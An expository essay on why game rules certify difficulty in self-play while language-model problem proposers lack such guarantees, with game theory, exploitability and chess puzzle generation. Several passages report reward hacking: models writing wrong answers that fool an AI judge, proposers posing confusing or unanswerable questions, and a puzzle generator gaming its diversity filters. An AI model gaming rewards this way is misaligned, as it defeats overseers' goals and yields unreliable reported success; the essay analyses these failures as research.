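# Why game rules make difficulty certifiable, why problems in natural language lack this, and what follows for self-play

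## Self-play, problem proposers and the claim about difficulty

Self-play is a family of training methods in which a machine-learning system's opponent, or the author of its problems, is the system itself, a copy or an earlier version. The usual first example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, and later programs that learned by self-play beat the best human players of Go, chess and poker. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a wider definition that includes any learner that keeps improving against a changing set of opponents. Researchers have recently applied self-play to large language models, which can play text games against themselves or write problems for themselves to solve.

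Self-play depends on problems that are difficult but still make sense. A learner gains little from a problem it can already solve, and nothing useful from one it fails only because the problem is senseless. One argument holds that the rules of a game guard against senseless problems, while a model that writes problems in ordinary language has no such rules to follow.

### Learning from a reward that a computer can check

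Game programs and language models that train by self-play mostly use reinforcement learning. The model acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely. A language model's actions are the words it writes. Suppose it writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem, and a program gives each answer 1 if it matches the correct number and 0 if it doesn't. The training step then makes the successful answers more probable and the failed ones less probable. Most methods first subtract an average from each reward, commonly the mean reward of the attempts at the same problem, so that each answer is judged by how much better or worse it did than average. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward is zero after the subtraction and the model learns nothing from the problem.

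The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer or a played game counts as a success. It may be a calculator, a Python interpreter, a proof checker, the engine that runs a board game, or another language model acting as judge. Some of these are much easier for a learner to fool than others.

### Symmetric self-play

In symmetric self-play, both players try to win the same game, with the seats swapped or drawn at random. *SPADE* (2026) begins its history of self-play with TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned this way in the 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaZero followed in 2017. According to the blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017), it needed only the rules of a two-player strategy game and a lot of hardware to approach perfect play. Language models later trained through self-play too, first in adversarial word games and then in the multi-turn contests of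 *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025).

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for text games. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the model receives the rules and an empty board and replies with a move. The game engine, a program that encodes the rules, checks that the move is legal, updates the board and shows the new position to the same model, which now plays the other side. The two sides alternate until the engine finds three marks in a row or a full board. The engine then gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, or 0 to both for a draw. Training treats each side in turn as the learner and the other side's moves as a fixed part of the environment.

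In this round, the first player's moves create the position that the second player faces, so nobody writes a problem. The first player makes those moves to win under the same rules, and the engine alone decides the result. Tic-tac-toe, like Go and chess, is also zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The average reward over both seats is therefore always zero, which is why Li and colleagues define the training objective for one seat at a time. A model's record against its own copy cannot show improvement, because the copy has improved just as much, so researchers have to measure progress against some other opponent or test.

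The arrangement does supply a curriculum, a sequence of challenges that get harder as the learner improves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) says that self-play produces opponents of similar skill, but that training can also cycle, with the player forgetting how to beat earlier versions of itself.

### The proposer-solver loop

The other form is asymmetric. A proposer (also called a challenger, setter, conjecturer or teacher) writes problems, and a solver tries to solve them. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), people supply only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The proposer generates questions on that topic, and reinforcement learning trains both the proposer and the solver. A single model may fill both roles, or two copies may train separately, as in R-Zero (2025).

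*Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a version that uses computer code. In each round, the proposer writes a short program and an input for it. For example, the program might drop repeated items from a list and reverse what is left, and the input might be the list 4, 7, 4, 2. An interpreter runs the program, and its output, 2, 7, 4, becomes the correct answer. A filter called a gate then decides whether the problem may enter the training data. If it does, the solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output without running any code.

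The solver makes several attempts at the same problem, and the solve rate is the share that the verifier marks correct. *CompassPlay* (2026) scores each of k attempts 0 or 1 and divides the sum by k to get the solve rate s, so two correct attempts out of eight give s = 0.25. The solver receives a reward for each correct attempt, but the proposer's reward usually rises as s falls, provided that at least one attempt succeeds.

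In this loop, the proposer writes a problem, and the solver's failures measure its difficulty. The proposer need not be able to solve the problem itself. Correctness depends on the verifier, which is reliable in the code version because the interpreter produces one definite answer, but a word problem has no interpreter. Its answers can be marked only if the problem is valid, meaning that it has one clear reading and a definite correct answer or success condition. Even a partly formal set-up doesn't guarantee validity. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models on questions about video and takes the correct answers from an execution trace, so no model has to judge them. However, the proposer still words the question and the wrong options freely, and they can be ambiguous or invalid, or give the answer away.

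A model trained against a weak check learns to exploit it. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured a case with grade-school mathematics problems and Qwen3 models, an open family. A language model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, while a separate exact-match test, hidden from the judge, measured true accuracy. During self-play, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. The models had learned to write wrong answers that looked right, and a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of those errors. Zhou had suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, which helps to explain the low accuracy. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a stronger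 solver would have left less room for the effect.

Zhou's models hacked the reward through their answers. A proposer can also hack it through its questions, because a confusing question lowers the solve rate just as a deep one does. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) identifies finding a reliable reward, one that stops errors from spreading and resists hacking, as a central obstacle to the proposer-solver approach.

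### From Go to language models

Researchers wanted self-play for language models anyway, for two reasons. The first was a shortage of data. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observe that most sources of high-quality human text are nearly exhausted, and they see self-play as a way for models to generate their own experience. The second was the success of self-play in games, which seemed to show a path. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, learned from human games, then gained strength from heavy computation during play, and finally went far past human level by playing itself. Language models already had counterparts to the first two stages, in training on internet text and then long chains of reasoning, but they had none for self-play.

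On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of Tesla's self-driving work, said that AlphaGo became good at Go by playing against itself. He asked why a language model could not similarly "create a bunch of problems that another LLM is learning to solve", while "always trying to serve more and more difficult problems". He said that no one had done it yet, then, more cautiously, that he had seen nothing convincing. The second statement is fairer, since Chen and colleagues had published their system two months before and R-Zero also existed, though its gains levelled off after a few rounds.

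Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, had in effect replied in June 2025. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he went through the three stages of AlphaGo and granted that the analogy was tempting, but said, "The challenge is that Go is this two-player zero-sum game." In such games, according to Brown, self-play converges to a minimax strategy, one that does not lose on average whatever the opponent does. The next section gives the conditions for this guarantee. If you try the same thing in mathematics, he said, "you're going to end up with really weird behavior". For example, a model that poses hard questions for another to solve could ask for 30-digit multiplication, which is very difficult for language models. Brown said this would "not really" be progress "in the dimension that we want".

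A 30-digit multiplication is a valid problem. It has one reading and one answer, a calculator can check it, and it is hard for a model without tools. Brown objects that this difficulty is useless, not that the question is broken, and an argument about "real" difficulty can easily confuse the two objections.

Brown also remarks in passing that a poser and a solver with opposed interests are playing something like a two-player zero-sum game. If so, zero-sum rewards alone cannot be what protects Go. Any protection must come from the rules, which determine what the players may do and what they must do to win.

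### The argument about rules

The forum post *Self-Play By Analogy* gives an informal version of the argument. Its author writes that chess suits self-play because "the rules are evident and the success condition is clear", and that language has neither property. The author mainly worries that a model talking to itself would drift into a private dialect. Li and colleagues come closer to the point about difficulty when they contrast games with systems in which a model writes its own training problems. They say the reward in a game is the outcome, "which the proposer cannot manipulate". The full argument has five steps.

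1. The rules of a game fix which actions are legal, what follows from each action and what counts as success.
2. Failure in a game therefore reflects strategic demand, that is, the planning, calculation or reasoning about an opponent that good play in the position requires.
3. Training rewards a proposer of language problems for the solver's failure itself.
4. A proposer can bring about failure without posing anything truly difficult.
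5. It is therefore safer to run self-play for a long time in games than with problems in language.

"Safer" here means only that training is less likely to stall or to reward the wrong thing. The following sections test each of the three premises against theory and experiment. The first is close to a definition of a game, although a program meant to implement the rules may contain mistakes. The second is an inference, and a player can lose for reasons other than a lack of strategy, such as misreading the board. The third depends on how the reward is designed. Chen and colleagues, for instance, reward the proposer for problems that are neither too easy nor too difficult.

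*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) directly defends the fourth and fifth. In it, a single model both plants bugs in software and tries to repair them. An appendix argues that in Go or chess, extensive self-play can be expected to reach superhuman skill, given enough computing power and a large enough model. But if a challenger is rewarded according to the solve rate and controls the tests, a clever enough one can write a test that passes at random with whatever probability earns it the most reward, regardless of what the solver learns. The appendix therefore recommends shallow self-play for such systems, with the challenger tied to large and varied real code and kept close to its original instructions.

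This is an analysis of what a challenger could do. According to the appendix, a model unaware of its own training situation might never find such a strategy, however capable it was. The setting also complicates the fifth premise, because the problems are bugs in running code and programs do the checking. The trouble still arises because the challenger is free to shape the task, so the line between safe and unsafe self-play may not run exactly between games and language.

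## What the rules of a game fix and what a loss proves

Game theory has an exact definition of a game, which shows which claims about difficulty follow from the rules alone and which need further proof.

### The parts of a game

DeepMind researchers wrote down the standard definitions when they released a library of games and learning algorithms, which Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, describe. In a simplified form, a two-player game has five parts:

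- States: the positions that can arise, including whose turn it is and anything from the past that the rules refer to.
- Legal actions: for each state s, the set A(s) of moves that a player may make there.
- A transition rule: the next state T(s, a) that follows when a player takes action a in state s. If the game has dice or cards, the rule gives a probability for each possible next state.
- Observations: what each player sees of the state. A chess player sees all of it, while a poker player doesn't see the opponent's cards.
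- Payoffs: a number for each player when the game ends, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a zero-sum game the two numbers always add up to zero.

Each part removes a possible dispute. In tic-tac-toe, the set of legal actions rules out marking an occupied square. The transition rule determines which stones leave the board after a capture in Go, and the payoffs determine who won. The observations fix what a player could have known, so a poker player who loses to a hidden ace can't object that the problem left out a necessary fact. The generated games of Li and colleagues follow the same division. The code written for each new game determines only whether an action is legal, what the next state is and who has won, while shared code that no game can alter handles observations and rewards.

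The state of a game sometimes has to include more than the board position. Under Chinese rules, a Go player may not recreate any earlier position, so the legal moves depend on the game's history. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) therefore counts the history as part of the configuration. Japanese rules forbid only immediate recapture in a local fight called a ko. With three such fights on the board, the players can repeat the same positions forever, and the game then has no result.

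A fixed payoff rule determines the winner of a game even when human players would say the other side won. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. One version of the adversary left a few weak stones inside territory that KataGo had surrounded, then induced KataGo to pass. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo had trained under the scoring rules for computer Go, which gave it no points for territory with enemy stones in it, so the adversary won. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found the same trick against their own copy of AlphaZero, and remark that human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. The result is beyond dispute under the rules that the program used, but those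 rules cannot establish whether they capture what people mean by Go.

### Outcome, winning line and hardness

To say that a game "certifies" something may mean any of three things, and their costs are very different.

A game engine can certify the outcome of a finished two-player game by replaying the moves and reading off the payoff. This takes little computation, growing only with the length of the game, and self-play needs nothing more to assign its rewards.

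Certifying that a player can force a win from a given position takes far more work, because the claim covers games that nobody has played. One won game is poor evidence, since the loser may have blundered. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, describe the logical form of the claim: there exists a move for one side such that, for every reply, there exists another move, and so on to the end. A single list of moves can prove that a one-player puzzle is solvable, but proving a forced win requires a strategy with a reply to every move the opponent might make.

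The standard method works backwards from the end. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, writes v(s) for the value of a position to the player about to move, where +1 is a forced win, 0 a draw and −1 a forced loss. The rules give the values of finished positions. For every earlier position,

v(s) = the largest value of −v(T(s, a)) over all legal actions a.

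The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for one side is equally bad for the other. A position is therefore winning if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and losing if every move leaves the opponent in a winning position. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that in finite two-player games without chance or hidden information, each side can secure at least a draw unless the other has a forced win.

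Game researchers distinguish three degrees of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if the value of the starting position is known, weakly solved if a strategy that achieves that value is also known, and strongly solved if optimal play is known from every legal position. It is possible to know the value without knowing a strategy that achieves it. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. John Nash proved that the first player can win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show how to win. According to *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), researchers weakly solved checkers in 2007 and Othello in 2023, while chess and Go remain unsolved.

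The rules of a game don't define how hard a position is. Difficulty is relative to a player and the amount of search it does. Garrido Merchán had a language model write out every weight of small neural networks for ten games, without any training, and checked the networks against exact solutions where these could be computed. In two simple chess endgames, the networks succeeded in 84.9% and 100% of cases on one-move tactics, but in only 0.57% and 9.13% in full play against an opponent. A player that used the same hand-written evaluation of positions but looked two moves ahead (one by each side) beat the network in every game. Chess programs offer one way to quantify difficulty for a given player and amount of search.

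### Nim and the lost position

Nim is simple enough to illustrate all three claims. The game starts with several heaps of objects. Two players take turns choosing a heap and removing one or more objects from it, and whoever takes the last object wins.

With heaps of 1, 2 and 3, the player to move has six possible moves, and all six lose:

| Move from 1, 2, 3 | Heaps left | Opponent's winning reply |
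|---|---|---|
| Take the heap of 1 | 2, 3 | Reduce 3 to 2 |
| Reduce 2 to 1 | 1, 1, 3 | Take the heap of 3 |
| Take the heap of 2 | 1, 3 | Reduce 3 to 1 |
| Reduce 3 to 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Take the heap of 1 |
| Reduce 3 to 1 | 1, 1, 2 | Take the heap of 2 |
| Take the heap of 3 | 1, 2 | Reduce 2 to 1 |

Every reply in the table leaves two equal heaps. After that, the opponent copies each move on the other heap and so always takes the last object.

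With heaps of 1, 2 and 4, there are seven possible moves. The only winning one is to reduce the 4 to 3, which leaves the opponent in the lost position shown in the table. After any of the other six, the opponent can reply by leaving just two equal heaps.

A shortcut avoids the search. It consists of writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. The player to move loses against good play exactly when every column has an even number of ones. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 become 001, 010 and 011, so every column has an even number. Heaps of 1, 2 and 4 become 001, 010 and 100, so every column has an odd number. Demaine and Hearn use the same rule, expressed as the XOR operation, to show that a computer can play Nim perfectly and very quickly. The position 1, 2, 4 is therefore trivial for anyone who knows the rule, but a player who picks moves at random finds the right one on average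 once in seven tries.

Now suppose that a model in training has to move first from 1, 2, 3 and loses to a competent opponent. The loss doesn't show that it played badly, because no move would have saved it. An exercise that asked for the winning move in this position would be as impossible as a word problem that contradicts itself. Clear rules, like those of Nim, don't guarantee that the player to move can win.

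A player who moves first from 1, 2, 4 and loses must have made a mistake, but we need the analysis above to know this. Playing the game twice and exchanging seats can reveal a mistake without any analysis. By Zermelo's theorem, either the player in one seat can force a win or both players can force a draw. Someone who loses from both seats has therefore missed at least a draw in one of them, even if nobody knows which.

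### Why exchanging seats sets a floor

The same idea works for games with chance and hidden information if one uses average results. Li and colleagues note that most games favour the player who moves first. Tossing a coin to decide who moves first removes this advantage.

Let g(x, y) be the average payoff to the player who moves first and follows plan x, when the other player follows plan y. A full strategy X needs a plan for each seat, X₁ for moving first and X₂ for moving second. If a fair coin assigns the seats, the average payoff of X against Y is

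u(X, Y) = ½ g(X₁, Y₂) − ½ g(Y₁, X₂).

The minus sign appears because the game is zero-sum, so X loses whatever Y wins from the first seat. Exchanging X and Y only reverses the sign, so u(Y, X) = −u(X, Y). It follows that u(X, X) = 0, so any strategy breaks even against a copy of itself.

Suppose one player in a symmetric zero-sum game must announce a strategy before the opponent chooses a reply. The opponent can copy the strategy and break even, so the player cannot guarantee more than zero. If the opponent announces first, the player can do the copying and is sure of at least zero. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that in a finite two-player zero-sum game the order of announcement makes no difference to what a player can guarantee, as long as players may choose among their strategies at random. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications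 to Complexity Theory* states this as the fact that revealing a randomised strategy first "is not a disadvantage". The player's guarantee is therefore the same in both orders, and since it is at most zero in one and at least zero in the other, it must be exactly zero. Brandl (2016) uses the same copying argument in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

This number is the value of the game. Because it is zero, there is a strategy X* with u(X*, Y) ≥ 0 for every opponent Y, so X* never loses on average. In rock-paper-scissors, X* plays each move with equal probability. Noam Brown had this minimax strategy in mind when he defended self-play for games like Go and poker. The theorem shows only that the strategy exists, not that training will find it.

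The derivation also shows what a losing record proves. The exploitability of a strategy Y is the most that any opponent could win against it on average:

e(Y) = the largest value of u(X, Y) over all strategies X.

Lanctot and colleagues define exploitability as the average, over the two seats, of what a best-responding opponent could win, which gives the same number here. Since e(Y) is a maximum, u(X, Y) is a lower bound on it for any opponent X. If X and Y play 100 games with the seats evenly shared, and X wins 60 and loses 40, X has won 0.2 points per game, so the exploitability of Y is probably about 0.2 or more. The standard error over 100 games is about 0.1, so X's true average might be a good deal smaller. More games would make the estimate more precise.

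The winning strategy X proves that Y can be beaten by this margin, and anyone who doubts it can run X against Y again. The loser could also have done better, because X* would at least have broken even against X. We can conclude this without knowing what X* is.

### How much a loss says about the loser

A loss from both seats proves that better play was possible, but it may give little indication of how much better or how difficult that play would have been. Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability is a poor measure in chess. A strong program that always plays the same moves is maximally exploitable if one clever line beats it, because an opponent who knows the line wins every time. A program that resigns on the first move gets the same score. The researchers propose asking how hard a weakness is to find, as well as whether one exists.

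To do this, they fixed one program's strategy and trained a second program to beat it. In chess, the second program learned to exploit an AlphaZero-style program trained on 50,000 batches of games, but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. In Go, it found an exploit at every level of search they tested, though this took much longer when the fixed program searched more. Failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that a program is strong, since the chess opponent may have won too rarely at the start to learn anything.

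The experiments on KataGo show most clearly that a player can win without deep strategy. After blocking the early-pass trick, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move and was already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, but it lost to human amateurs.

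These losses were genuine, since the adversary made only legal moves and KataGo could have answered them better. But a weak human player could handle opponents of this kind, so the adversary had found a blind spot in KataGo rather than positions that demanded superhuman planning. The second step of the argument about rules, that failure in a game reflects strategic demand, therefore holds only in a weaker form. A losing record with equal seats shows that the loser fell short of play that the rules allowed, but not that the shortfall lay in planning or calculation.

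### A question has no floor

Even the weaker conclusion fails for a problem that a proposer writes in ordinary language. Let r(q, a) be 1 if the verifier accepts answer a to question q, and 0 otherwise. A solver that fails scores 0, so it fell short by the best score that any answer could have earned. That best score is 1 for a valid question, but 0 for a question that no answer can satisfy, in which case the solver has not fallen short at all.

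The question "A train leaves at noon and travels for three hours. How far does it go?" can't be answered because it doesn't give the train's speed. If the proposer has recorded 240 kilometres as the correct answer, a solver may fail every attempt, as it might with a hard theorem. The solve rate is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish an unanswerable question from a hard one. Showing that a solver could have done better requires a witness, such as a worked answer, and a verifier that is right to accept it. In a symmetric game, the copying argument establishes a minimum achievable result before anyone has played a move.

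Declaring the contest between proposer and solver zero-sum does not help. If the sets of questions and answers are finite, the minimax theorem guarantees that the contest has a value, but that value need not be zero because the two never exchange roles. If the proposer may ask unanswerable questions, the solver cannot guarantee any success.

If the two models took turns proposing and solving, the contest would be symmetric and its value would again be zero. But the strategy that never loses might be to ask unanswerable questions whenever it is one's turn to propose. A losing record would then prove that the loser had something to learn, but only something worthless. Symmetry therefore protects training only when the rules also limit moves to ones worth answering. The rules of Go do this, in the sense that a player can trouble the opponent only by placing stones that may help win the game.

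### The cost of certifying a position

The floor that comes from equal seats applies to whole strategies over many games. Certifying a single position requires working out its value, which is much harder in some games than in others. Nim has its shortcut, but no such shortcut can exist for chess and Go generalized to boards of any size.

Ordinary chess has only finitely many positions, so a large enough table could list the result of each one. Complexity theorists therefore study boards of every size and ask how the time needed to decide who wins grows with the board. Chess without any rule to stop endless games and Go under Japanese rules are both EXPTIME-complete. This means that they are among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and that every correct method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Demaine and Hearn stress that this is a true lower bound, one of the few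 in the field. It doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

Small changes in the rules change how hard a game is to solve, as Bläser and Czerner explain. If chess ends in a draw after a set number of moves without progress, and that number grows only polynomially with the board, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. A computer can then solve it with modest memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. A rule against repeated positions makes every game finite but raises the difficulty, because a player has to consider all earlier positions. With such a rule, chess and checkers are complete for exponential space (EXPSPACE-complete). Bläser and Czerner proved the same for Go under Chinese rules when the input includes a compact circuit that computes whether a position has already occurred. Whether it also holds when the input is only the position remains open.

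These results describe the worst case and don't show that typical positions are hard to decide. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, who proved the result for chess, doubted that players could reach the positions in their proof from any reasonable start. Endgame tables are a better guide to how much computation it takes to solve positions on the ordinary board. A computer builds such a table backwards from checkmate and stores the exact value of every position with a given number of pieces, counting kings and pawns.

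According to *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, almost a hundred times as many as with seven. The site now offers exact values for those in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path. These tables take up 63 tebibytes and cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endgames that occur in real games. A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and full tables for even eight are "not on the horizon".

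The same tables show that the certified outcome of a game can differ from the certified value of a position in it. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had exactly one move that would have held the draw. The result of the game was clear on the day, but analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only this move would draw. Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game in 1976 from a position that Lichess now lists as a win for White.

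Self-play doesn't need this search, because it uses only the outcomes of games, which take little computation to determine however large the board is. A designer who wants a set of positions known to be winnable and known to defeat a given solver has to spend the computation on the search or settle for a strong program's estimate.

### Luck, hidden information, more players and shared interests

Chess and Go suit the argument unusually well because they have two players, no chance, no hidden information and strictly opposed interests. A loss proves less in a game that lacks any one of these properties.

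The theory still holds for games with luck, but each result is less informative. The value of a backgammon match with equal seats is still zero on average, yet a perfect player will often lose a single game to bad dice. *Random-Turn Hex and other selection games* analyses the extreme case where a coin toss before each turn decides who moves. Every optimal strategy for one player is also optimal for the other, and when both follow the same one, the coin tosses alone decide who wins. A reward of −1 then gives no information about the loser's play, and only an average over many games can reveal a weakness.

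With hidden information the lower bound still holds, but it can be very loose, so an even or slightly negative record can hide a serious weakness. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, because it is equivalent to a game in which one player chooses first and keeps the choice hidden until the other has chosen. A player who always picks rock breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, but loses every game to one who has noticed the pattern. Timbers and colleagues measured the effect in two small games by matching a nearly optimal player against one that ordinary reinforcement learning had left slightly more exploitable than a player who moves at random. In Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, the nearly optimal player won only about 30% of what the best possible opponent would have won against the same player. In Liar's Dice it won 87%.

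A three-player game may have no strategy that guarantees breaking even on average. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays one point to each of them. The game is zero-sum and its rules are the same for everyone. A player who chooses heads with probability x loses 2x points on average if the other two both choose tails, and 2(1 − x) if they both choose heads. At least one of these losses is always one point or more. Every strategy therefore loses on average against some pair of opponents, so a losing record doesn't show that the player missed a safe strategy.

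Payoffs that don't sum to zero cause a different problem, because both sides can fail together. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must choose left or right, with one point for each if they pass safely and none if they collide. A model that trains with copies of itself may learn to always choose left and score a point every time. If it then meets a partner that has learned to choose right, both score nothing, even though neither convention is better and neither player has outplayed the other. Negotiation is partly like this, since two sides can both gain from a deal or both lose by failing to reach one. Li and colleagues include negotiation among their text games but settle each game as a win, a loss or a draw, so a deal that leaves both players better off can have at most one winner.

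## Measuring how hard a game position is

Difficulty depends on who is trying to solve a problem, so researchers usually measure it by choosing a solver and recording how well it does. They have used visitors to a puzzle site, chess engines that search to increasing depths, and exact solvers for optimisation problems. Another approach is to use the size of the problem instead, such as the length of a list that a model has to sort. These measures often give conflicting results, and a model trained to raise one of them may do so in unintended ways.

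### Ratings from human attempts

Lichess takes its puzzles from real games and rates each one based on how people do on it. It treats every attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle, which the puzzle wins if the solver fails. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's. A solver rated 200 points below the puzzle should therefore succeed about 24% of the time. Lichess uses a later system, Glicko-2, which works on the same principle but also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

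A puzzle rating is in effect a solve rate, adjusted for who attempted the puzzle, so it reflects the habits of human chess players as well as the position. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) says that difficulty depends on factors beyond basic game theory, including how players of different strength perceive tactical patterns. The ratings carry over to language models to some extent. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports significant correlations between the ratings and the models' solve rates, although nobody has calibrated the scale for language models.

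### Critical depth

A chess engine can measure the difficulty of a position without any human attempts. Stockfish, a very strong engine, searches a position to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, where depth is roughly the number of single moves it looks ahead. It ranks the possible moves at each depth. The critical depth is the first depth at which it ranks first the same move as in its longest search. For example, if that move is a queen sacrifice that looks like a blunder at shallower depths and first ranks top at depth 14, the critical depth is 14.

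Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) used this number to train a puzzle generator at Google DeepMind, described in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*. They wanted counter-intuitive puzzles, in which the right move looks bad or doesn't come to mind. To find a suitable measure, they collected counter-intuitive and ordinary positions and tested how well various search statistics ranked the counter-intuitive ones first. On 41 test positions, critical depth had an average precision of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order would score about 0.55.

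A more obvious measure, the gap between a shallow and a deep search's estimates of the best move's value, did much worse, scoring only 0.32. A large gap need not mean that the move is surprising, since an obvious capture can also turn out to be stronger than it first looked. The test set was small, but the difference suggests that the point at which an engine finds a move is a better indicator of human intuition than the size of the change in the move's evaluation.

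The final score combines critical depth with a small deduction for captures, which players tend to consider anyway. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, write it as

r = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9,

where d is the critical depth, capped at 50, and v is the value of any captured piece, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A position counts as counter-intuitive if r is above 0.1. A move that captures nothing therefore qualifies from depth 7, and one that takes a queen from depth 13. These are shallow searches for a modern engine, so the test excludes obvious moves but doesn't establish that a puzzle is hard for Stockfish.

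### DeepMind's puzzle generator

Feng and colleagues first trained a 200-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles to generate chess positions as strings of characters. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, giving each finished position a reward of 1 if it passed tests for uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness, 0 if it was legal but failed either test, and −2 if it was illegal.

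The uniqueness test requires one move to be much better than all the others. Stockfish's evaluation of a move, c, is in hundredths of a pawn, and the formula

w = 2/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1

converts it into a winning chance between −1 and 1. The best move's winning chance must exceed the second-best move's by at least 0.5. An advantage of three pawns gives w ≈ 0.50, so a position just passes if one move gains three pawns and the next best leaves the game level. It fails if two moves lead to advantages of nine and six pawns, because their winning chances are 0.93 and 0.80 and either move should win easily. If Stockfish sees a forced checkmate within 15 moves, the test instead requires that no alternative also leads to mate.

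The test then repeats these checks on later moves of the solution, but only against the reply Stockfish rates best. For positions without a forced mate, only the first move has to pass. The result is a strong program's estimate, not a proof, that one move stands out.

Training raised the share of generated positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%. The best of four models trained only on Lichess puzzles reached 0.4%. The pass rate was 2.1% for the Lichess puzzles themselves and 0.03% for positions from ordinary games. Almost all of the generator's improvement came from producing more counter-intuitive positions, since the share with a unique solution stayed around 20%. Lichess had already filtered its puzzles for uniqueness, which gave them an advantage over the generated positions in this comparison.

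Eight strong players, with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400, then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. All forty puzzles had passed both tests. The booklet in the table is a collection that experienced players helped choose from the output of several generation methods.

| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
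| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 2.53 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Generator, automatic choice | 2.28 | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Booklet | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The difficulty ratings hardly differ, which is unsurprising for puzzles that all passed the same tests. The ratings for creativity and fun vary much more. The automatically chosen puzzles scored higher than the Lichess puzzles on both, and the booklet scored highest, probably because people helped choose its puzzles. People may also disagree about these qualities. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), which collects three well-known chess experts' reviews of the booklet, reports that even very strong experts often disagreed about a puzzle's creative merit.

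### How the generator gamed its reward

These results came only after several failures. Feng and colleagues first used the reward described above plus a bonus for randomness in the model's output. After several hundred training steps, the average reward rose sharply towards 1, meaning that nearly every position passed, but the model was repeating one puzzle that met both criteria. With further training, it produced mostly illegal positions. A larger bonus prevented the repetition, but the model then crowded the board with pieces and its average reward never rose above zero.

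The researchers next rewarded a position only if it differed enough from earlier successful ones. They measured the difference by the number of changes needed to turn one board into the other. The model responded by moving irrelevant pieces while keeping the same tactic and solution. The researchers therefore also compared the solutions, and withheld the reward from positions that the model wrote with too little randomness. All these filters combined kept training stable for 5,000 steps.

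The model also learned to add pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. Such positions are legal, because a pawn can promote, but they rarely occur in real games. More than 30% of the generated positions had too many pieces of some kind. The researchers cut this to about 5% by setting the reward for such positions to zero. To keep the boards realistic, they also penalised the model for drifting from its original version and mixed 100,000 good Lichess puzzles into the training data.

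Some positions looked harder than they were because of how Stockfish searches. If the defender can give a series of pointless checks, Stockfish has to search longer and finds the solution later, even though the idea behind it is no deeper. Feng and colleagues say their filters reduced the various kinds of reward hacking, but they still regard human experts as the final judges of creativity.

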